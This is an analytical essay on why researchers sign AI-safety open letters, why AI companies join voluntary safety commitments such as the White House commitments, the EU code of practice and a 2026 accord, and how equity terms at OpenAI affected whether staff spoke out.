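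In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms all humans at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably and the public strongly supports doing so. More than 700 people signed on the first day, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025).

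| Statement | Request | Signatures | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models beyond GPT-4 for six months | 31,810 on the institute's website | Did not sign |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Hundreds of experts and public figures at launch | All signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | 134,015 on the institute's website in 2026 | Not among the names announced |

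The signature totals are rough. Some writers reported more than 50,000 signatures on the pause letter within two months, but that figure may have included names the institute had not yet checked. The institute admitted that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked. The 2025 total includes members of the public, and about 5,000 of the signatures came from another campaign group's petition, so it is a poor measure of how many researchers agreed.

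A longer letter gives people more to disagree with. If a letter contains ten claims and a researcher has a 90 per cent chance of accepting each one, independently of the others, she has only about a 35 per cent chance of accepting all ten. The extinction statement contains one claim and mentions no law, deadline or company, so even an opponent of all AI regulation could sign it.

The company chiefs did not sign again in 2025, even though the superintelligence statement has only 30 words. It calls for a prohibition on something that several leading companies openly aim to build. Supporters of a short text can also interpret it differently. Russell, quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described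 it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

### What the pause letter's signatories said

The best direct evidence on motives comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a coursework study by two MIT students that was not peer reviewed. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories of the pause letter whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26 per cent. They interviewed 21 people, and others filled in a questionnaire. The students acknowledged that their sample was small and biased.

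Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Participants were more divided on whether a pause would be desirable. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it a particularly wise idea, and the software researcher James Koppel thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Most participants did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter, and worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

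So people did not treat the letter as a list of claims to accept or reject one by one. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics, said that he had weighed it up and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". What they shared was a view that AI companies were moving too fast and a wish to say so publicly. They hoped to reach three audiences:

- Developers, who might want to slow down but feared losing ground to competitors. Reiner thought that the letter gave cautious companies "some cover".
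- Regulators. The roboticist Alan Winfield said: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will."
- The public, whose attention some signatories valued even if the pause never came. Koppel said he would do a lot to persuade one person to take the risks more seriously.

These answers suggest that p in the participation rule should be the chance that one signature helps the letter get press coverage. Few signatories thought they could bring about a pause, but many thought a letter with impressive names would get into the newspapers. An early signature from a well-known professor could help with that, but the thirty-thousandth signature could not. The institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publication, which may have made each of them feel that their own name counted, and a request from a colleague is also harder to refuse than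 one on a website.

Reiner's remark about cover describes an assurance game. A manager who wants to delay a model can do so more easily if hundreds of respected people have just asked for a delay. The organisers of both later statements similarly wanted to create "common knowledge" among researchers, meaning that people who worry about AI would know how many others do, and would know that those others know it too.

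All the reasons in the study are purposive, but its method made that likely. The students' questionnaires included questions about what had made people sign and what they hoped would follow, but none about whether friends had signed, who had asked them to sign, or what their employers thought. Few people would volunteer that they signed because everyone in their department had. The students also let interviewees read and approve how the paper represented them.

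The timing of the interviews also makes the answers less reliable. Most took place in late April 2023, when the letter had received enormous publicity but no laboratory had paused. Someone who had hoped for a pause in March might by then have preferred to remember wanting only attention for the issue. Interviewing signatories before the letter was published would have avoided this problem. One anonymous participant admitted to not having read the whole letter, so it is hard to attribute that signature to conviction about its contents. Trust in the people who asked for it may be the reason.

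The participants also disagreed about what regulation should do. None thought that AI could be left entirely to the free market, but their proposals ranged from scrutiny of training data to controls like those on nuclear weapons. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry but not for research. That position is reasonable because safety depends so much on research, though it would also exempt researchers like him from the rules.

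### How much a signature can show

A professor can sign a letter in five minutes without losing her job or committing to anything further, so her signature is weak evidence that she would do anything more demanding, though it may still be honest. Many of the named participants in Struckman and Kupiec's study were academics, and several had retired or nearly retired. Such people give up little by signing, but they also have little to gain financially, so there is less reason to suspect a hidden commercial motive.

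The motives of company founders are more open to doubt. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the pause letter. A halt to models beyond GPT-4 would have restrained OpenAI and perhaps one or two other companies while newcomers caught up. In response to a similar worry that foreign countries would catch up, the institute behind the letter argued that six months was too short. Musk had also been warning about AI for almost a decade, so he may have signed out of fear, for commercial advantage, or for both reasons.

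Critics suspected that the company chiefs who signed the extinction statement had commercial motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Claiming that a product might end humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may interest investors. The statement also required nothing of the signatories' companies.

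Marketing does not explain every signature, though. Hinton had left Google that same month, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers, and most of the professors had no product to sell. Even Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. This makes it less likely that he invented the warning to sell a chatbot, but it does not show that he would accept a costly law because of it.

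A signature reveals more about a researcher's motives when signing is risky. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories of the 2025 statement. They were calling for a ban on work that their employers might be planning, whereas colleagues who had signed the extinction statement did so alongside their own chief executives. Company staff took similar risks when they signed letters on the right to warn the public, on California's SB 1047 bill and, in July 2026, on slowing AI development.

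### Researchers who did not sign

Not signing is even harder to interpret, because a count of signatures groups people who object to a letter with people who have no opinion on AI policy. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose critique of language models appears in the pause letter's first footnote, rejected the letter. They thought it fed exaggerated ideas about AI and distracted from harm that companies were already doing, and they made their own call for regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, also refused to sign, writing in *Time* that the letter asked for too little.

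Surveys give a better idea of what the silent majority thinks. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest such survey, to find out whether technology companies' priorities and a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected researchers' views. They collected the answers in the summer of 2024 (*Visions, values, voices*, 2025). Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that, for the most part, extinction was not researchers' main worry.

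Another large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), seems to point the other way. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, about 15 per cent of those contacted. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

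Both results can be right. A researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent when asked for a number and still name misinformation as her main worry. Many pause-letter signatories did not expect a catastrophe, so the belief that AI might destroy humanity is neither necessary nor sufficient for signing.

Low response rates can also skew survey results. Suppose a third of all researchers were seriously worried, and 20 per cent of them replied to a survey, compared with 12.5 per cent of the rest. The overall response rate would be 15 per cent, but worried researchers would supply 44 per cent of the answers. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by revealing little about the subject in their invitations.

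Researchers are closer to agreement on regulation itself. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (Gottfried, Anderson and Pasquini, 2025) reports on 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom the Pew Research Center found through conference programmes. Among them, 56 per cent worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far, compared with 58 per cent of the general public. No complete list of AI experts exists, so the result describes only those who took part. But *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reviews earlier surveys, also finds broad support for regulation among experts.

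Specialists in AI safety and governance have backed particular measures by larger margins. Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 92 of them in 2023 and received 51 replies. Of the respondents, 98 per cent agreed that developers of highly general AI should assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it. Many of them already worked on governance, so the results do not show how typical technical researchers feel about taking part in governance.

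Agreeing with a survey question takes even less effort than signing a letter. Experts who support regulation may also not act on that support because they doubt the government will regulate well. In the Pew survey, 53 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. In the participation rule, V is the value of the law that legislators will actually pass. If a researcher values a good law at $1 million but the likely law at nothing, she has no reason to campaign for the likely law.

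### Technical work or policy work

Answering a government consultation or helping to draft a bill takes much longer than signing a letter, and the safety field is small, so researchers have stronger reasons to leave this work to others. Struckman and Kupiec cited an estimate from early 2023 that only 80 to 120 people worked full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. If 100 people each worked on policy for a month a year, the field would lose the equivalent of about eight full-time researchers. The field has grown since, but experienced people are still scarce.

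Researchers may also doubt their competence in policy. Someone who understands neural networks may know nothing about administrative law, and a badly drafted rule can do harm. For instance, restrictions on openly available models could hinder the outside scientists who study how those models work. A researcher who stays out of policy for this reason is not necessarily free riding.

Some researchers fear that AI safety will become one political party's cause and that the other party will oppose it. A scientist who seems partisan may lose the trust that made her useful to officials. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the 2025 statement, and this mix of signatories looks like an attempt to avoid seeming partisan. Researchers who speak publicly also take a personal risk, because an employer or funder may dislike what they say.

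Finally, many researchers believe that technical work does more good than signing letters, and for some of them it surely does. But people tend to enter research because they enjoy it, which gives them a motive to overrate its importance, just as an employee who owns shares in her company has a motive to think well of it.

Advocates of policy work reply that companies can ignore a safety method unless the law requires it. Cautious companies that adopt it will slow down and fall behind reckless ones that don't. Suppose two developers start level, and each year the reckless one doubles its models' capability while the cautious one, slowed by extra checks, improves its models by a factor of only 1.8. After three years the reckless company's models are 37 per cent more capable, and investors who favour the leader may widen the gap. Better safety research would then have made the cautious company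 safer, but the reckless company would have the most powerful models. If a law made both companies run the checks, neither would fall behind for doing so.

The argument for regulation assumes that safety is a commercial burden, which is not always true. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way of training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour. The technique later helped turn language models into useful chatbots, and companies adopted it without any law requiring them to because customers liked the results. The case for regulation is much stronger for measures that only add expense or delay, such as postponing a release to finish testing. Even then, policy work depends on technical work, because a legislature cannot sensibly require a test until somebody has invented a reliable one.

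The argument also does not show that any particular researcher should change jobs, since each can still leave policy work to the others. Helping part-time requires less sacrifice. A researcher who spends two days a year explaining her work to legislators' staff gives up less than 1 per cent of her working time. If she will not do even that, lack of time is probably not the main reason.

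## Why firms join voluntary safety commitments

If cautious AI companies fall behind reckless ones, their managers have a reason to want a common standard. A law could set one, but companies can also make promises to one another or to a government. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, examines the conditions under which companies would keep such promises. It argues that responsible development, meaning testing systems for danger, studying their social effects, and delaying or abandoning those that seem unsafe, can be a collective action problem between companies.

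Companies in most industries make safe products partly because customers, courts and regulators punish dangerous ones. Askell and colleagues expected all three pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a neural network, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A disaster could cost more than the company could pay in damages, and regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they rarely fall below the minimum standard set by regulation, lawsuits and customers. Without such a minimum, an AI company that cuts testing to move faster gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

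This reasoning assumes that companies gain an advantage by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that this advantage may be weak, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this and warned that treating companies as purely selfish can help make them so.

### Five conditions for cooperation

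Suppose two companies each choose whether to develop responsibly (cooperate) or not (defect). A company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects while the other cooperates, and d if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is the better choice when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, p must exceed (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to spend three months on tests, a was 3, b was 0 and d was 2, and c fell to 2.5 if customers distrusted untested models. With these values, each developer should test only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the other will.

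Askell and colleagues named five factors that make cooperation likelier. The table applies each one to the two developers, with invented numbers.

| Factor | Example in AI | Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Outside testers report on both companies' models | p rises from 70 to 85 per cent | 80 per cent, now reached |
| Shared upside | Hospitals buy more AI once the whole industry tests | a rises from 3 to 4 | 57 per cent |
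| Low exposure | Customers on long contracts wait for a delayed model | b rises from 0 to 1 | 67 per cent |
| Low advantage | Large buyers refuse untested models | c falls from 2.5 to 2 | 67 per cent |
| Shared downside | An accident at either company brings harsh rules for both | d falls from 2 to 1 | 67 per cent |

If c were still 4, as it was before customers grew wary, no amount of trust would be enough.

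The paper proposed four strategies to strengthen these factors: correcting false beliefs about rivals' intentions, sharing research on safety, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding companies that meet high standards, for instance with early access to new computing hardware. A voluntary agreement can contribute to all four. For example, companies can show rivals what they intend by signing publicly, and regular meetings make joint research easier. But a company also needs to know whether its rivals are keeping their word, and the agreements that followed did little to help it find out. Askell and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem. Companies can invest in safety to many different degrees, so nobody can say exactly when a company has broken a vague agreement.

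### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023, is not among the sixteen companies.

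The companies promised to:

- have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish their models' abilities and limits
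- study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer

Signing required little at first. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models more powerful than any yet released, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. So no company had to change a product it was already selling. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance. The companies meant to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

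In return, signatories got a favourable announcement from the White House and some freedom to choose their own methods. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and use the same approach in several countries, without designing every safeguard to minimise legal risk. Olson's point about group size also applies, because everyone would have noticed an absence from a group of seven. A company that refused would have risked its reputation with officials to avoid duties that hardly affected it yet.

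Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum was open only to companies that built such models and could show a commitment to safety, and it expected members to contribute to its joint work. Members can exchange information about risks through the Forum, which also publishes technical reports on carrying out safety policies.

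Members of the Forum get benefits that other firms don't. Those that had promised the White House they would join a forum for sharing information could count their membership towards keeping that promise. Members also help write the industry's account of good practice, which regulators who lack expertise may later use. Smaller developers have to work under the resulting standards despite having less say in them.

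### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and a company can sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that it meets them. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every supplier. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of the most capable models, who must give the EU's AI Office a written framework for identifying and controlling severe risks.

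The European Commission promised companies that signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral all signed. Google complained as it signed that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, which suggests that it signed for the legal benefits rather than out of enthusiasm for the rules.

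Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was on the wrong path and that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the rules very harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter an overreach.

Refusing to sign did not exempt either company from the Act, which allows fines on model suppliers of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Meta gained only the freedom to choose how to meet its legal duties. Companies also did not have to sign to have a voice in drafting. Independent experts consulted nearly a thousand participants, including developers, and wrote the code before anyone had to decide whether to sign. A wish for influence can therefore explain why companies took part in the consultation, but not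 why they signed.

xAI's choice tells us more about motives than Meta's does, because it separated safety from the rest. Someone who sincerely held Musk's stated fears about AI might well accept the safety chapter alone. But copyright rules also threaten the income of any company that trains models on huge quantities of other people's text and images. Belief and money therefore both predict what xAI did. Had it signed the copyright chapter and refused the safety one, the conviction would have been much harder to credit.

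### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a one-page agreement. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised four layers of control:

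- controls on its models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the process and receive the auditors' reports

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and a test that suit it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

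The idea for Trump's AI industry pledge came from a signatory, Zuckerberg, who also had a large say in its text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for China's president the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson and afterwards circulated a draft that Huang helped promote. Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

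Zuckerberg may have wanted to head off stricter rules. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, reported in early September that every binding AI review proposed in Washington had become voluntary, and that Zuckerberg had reportedly telephoned Trump about the latest proposal for a regulator. Meta's record also fits this explanation, since it signed the penalty-free White House commitments, refused a European code tied to a law, and then drafted an accord without penalties. But the call alone is not evidence of what he asked for, and the accord expressly states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, still said that Congress would eventually have to legislate, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*, so if the accord was meant to end the demand for a law, it had not done so that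 week.

The other signatories gave up little. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had offered earlier that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic also had a particular reason to show goodwill, because four days earlier an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk. Amodei suggested that the accord had not settled the matter, telling reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

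Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord, and neither did the heads of Palantir and the chipmaker AMD (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Not signing is poor evidence that they care less about safety, because Microsoft and Amazon had kept more of their 2023 promises, as far as outsiders could tell, than Nvidia, which signed.

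Smaller developers had less opportunity to influence Washington's rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described a White House meeting with the leading companies that August on how the government would handle frontier models. A company absent from such meetings may have to follow standards it cannot read and that its larger competitors helped write.

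The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Its board committee "will aim" to meet by then too. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they don't make it easier to punish the company.

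### What members did after signing

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

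OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 76.7 and Microsoft at 73.3. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7 per cent and Nvidia 50. The average was about 53 per cent.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight companies that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
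| Ten companies outside the Forum | 40.7% |

The companies did best where a promise suited their business or did not really apply to them. All of them reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Marking AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92.2 per cent, partly because companies that made no sound or image models passed automatically. Protecting model weights had the lowest, about 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

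A company that scored zero may still have kept its promises, because only the one on public reporting required it to publish anything, and it may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Apple also had only five months before the cut-off. A high score does not prove that signing changed anything. If a company already satisfied 20 of the 30 questions in June 2023 and satisfied 25 by the end of 2024, the promises can explain at most five of its points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' ordinary business already fitted the promises better, and they recommend that companies report what they changed because of them.

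The same doubt applies to the high scores of Forum members. Membership helped companies pass the questions on sharing information, and the Forum recruited large developers with established safety teams. Inflection signed in July 2023 but never joined the Forum, and it scored 36.7 per cent. Its low score may reflect the loss of most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 rather than its absence from the Forum.

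Companies did little better at writing their own rules. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

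Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written, so a company with careful engineers and a short document would score badly. But rivals and regulators have little besides these documents to rely on. Many of the documents left the company free to decide later, for example by promising only that it "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate". In several, the company measured a model's danger relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without breaking any promise. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

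The typical company lagged furthest behind the best practice on oversight. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. The accord addresses this weakness with promises of an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is short and has no penalties, but it will achieve more than that suggests if all six signatories keep these promises.

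### Why a club without sanctions attracts poor performers

Other industries have tried self-regulation for longer. After a gas leak killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. The American version required members of the industry's main trade association to adopt codes of environmental and safety practice, but at first it had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for failing to follow them.

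*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the effects of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme, using about a decade of pollution records from American plants. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

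Suppose joining a voluntary code improves a clean company's reputation by $5 million and a dirty company's by $20 million, because the dirty one starts with a worse reputation. Full compliance would cost the clean company $1 million, since it already does most of what the code requires, and the dirty one $30 million. If inspectors check, the clean company joins and gains $4 million, while the dirty one would lose $10 million and stays out. If nobody checks, the dirty company joins, spends nothing and gains $20 million. Customers eventually notice that membership proves little, so its value falls and the clean company has less reason to stay.

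Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues note that it has a better reputation than Responsible Care, perhaps because it has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions. Two of their five factors probably also helped. A serious accident at any plant would endanger the whole industry, and most operators at the time had local monopolies, so a careless operator could not take customers from a careful one. AI developers share the first condition to some extent, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all, but they plainly have no local monopolies.

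The companies that signed the White House commitments earliest later scored best, and the average score fell as others joined. Responsible Care, by contrast, seems to have attracted the worst performers first. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so their results can't show whether signatories perform better than companies that didn't sign. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care members with non-members because American law required both to report their toxic releases. AI developers are not all required to keep an equivalent record of dangerous incidents, so nobody can yet repeat that test for AI.

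### How promises become law

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that these are a first step, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Once several companies have hired outside auditors, their rivals can no longer claim that doing so is impossible, and legislators can see which methods work before requiring them.

Keeping a voluntary commitment also changes what a company wants from the law. Suppose an outside audit costs $20 million a year. A company that already pays for one loses nothing if a law requires it, while rivals without one have to start paying. A company that signed for the publicity and never hired an auditor would have to pay the full amount. Signatories that kept their commitments should therefore be more willing to support a law with the same duties. If a signatory opposes such a law, that is a reason to ask whether it has kept its commitments, but not proof that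 it hasn't, because it may fear that officials will administer the law badly or add to it later.

There are signs of this progression. Under the EU's code, developers can use frameworks to show compliance with the AI Act, and state laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish one. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

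Turning a company's own promises into law can also discourage it from making precise ones. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, so a company that has made precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that has promised only to consider a pause. The maximum fine is small, about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but lawyers will still advise managers to write less. The European code reduces this problem by specifying what a signatory's framework must contain. Signatories therefore have less room to protect themselves with vague wording, so signing the code is better evidence of commitment than signing the accord.

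## Staff shares and speaking out at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an AI company is keeping its safety promises, but its employees often can. Many employees own shares in the company or expect to, so they may lose money if they report a broken promise. The effect varies a good deal with the terms of their shares, as events at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 and at Anthropic in 2026 illustrate.

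### The letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a commercial company, and the directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

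The staff had an obvious financial motive. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. If an employee hoped to sell $2 million of shares and thought her signature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the deal, signing would have been worth $2,000 to her for a few minutes' work. As with Google's Maven letter, each signature mattered somewhat, because only 770 people could sign and the directors could not run the company without them. Signing was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, its chief technology officer soon promised to match their pay, and nobody had to resign to sign.

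Money could therefore explain the letter by itself, but so could other motives. Many employees were loyal to Altman and credited him with the company's success. Many also distrusted the directors, who had accused him of dishonesty without giving an example. One director had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That may have been a fair reading of the non-profit's purpose, but it would have alarmed anyone who had spent years building the company. And once several hundred people had signed, anyone who hadn't stood out, which would have mattered most to employees who expected Altman to be their boss again within days.

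Later testimony supports each of these explanations but doesn't establish how much each one mattered. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that staff had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company. She said that some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, that others loved their team or their work, and that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner was defending her own decision, which gave her a reason to emphasise fear. But employees also told Business Insider in December 2023 that they had felt pressure to sign and that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft, which would mean the threat to leave was partly a bluff.

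Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding the board's resignation. In October 2025 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo of evidence against Altman. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. The staff had not seen the memo, so those who signed out of distrust were judging the directors on a two-line accusation, and some might have decided differently if they had seen the evidence. A law firm that investigated the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it had resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety, so the letter was not a vote against caution about AI.

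Money, loyalty, peer pressure and distrust all favoured signing, so we cannot tell from the letter which of them moved the staff. It would help to know whether any employees with many shares refused to sign, or any new recruits with none signed at once, but no public record matches signatures to shareholdings. The directors had the legal power to put the mission ahead of the share price, but they could not use it when nearly all the staff opposed them and had somewhere else to work.

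### The clause that put vested shares at risk

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been using its employees' equity to keep them quiet after they left. Staff held "profit participation units", which entitled them to part of the company's profits and worked much like shares. OpenAI could cancel departing employees' units, including vested ones, if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. The release contained a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and they could not reveal that they had made it. The company could also exclude former employees from future share sales, which could make their units very hard to sell because they did not trade on a stock exchange.

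Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He had left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He valued his vested units at about $1.7 million and said they made up at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Altman replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. The signature does not prove that he knew, since he may not have read what he signed, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse. Within days OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former employees from the promise of silence,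 unless the promise was mutual.

The participation rule shows why a clause that lets the company cancel vested units deters people from speaking out much more than ordinary share ownership does. Suppose someone with $1.7 million of vested units speaks in favor of a law that would cut the company's value by a tenth. If he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether it passes, his expected loss from the law is $17. If the company can cancel his units for speaking, and he sees a one in ten chance that it will, his expected loss from cancellation is $170,000, ten thousand times as much.

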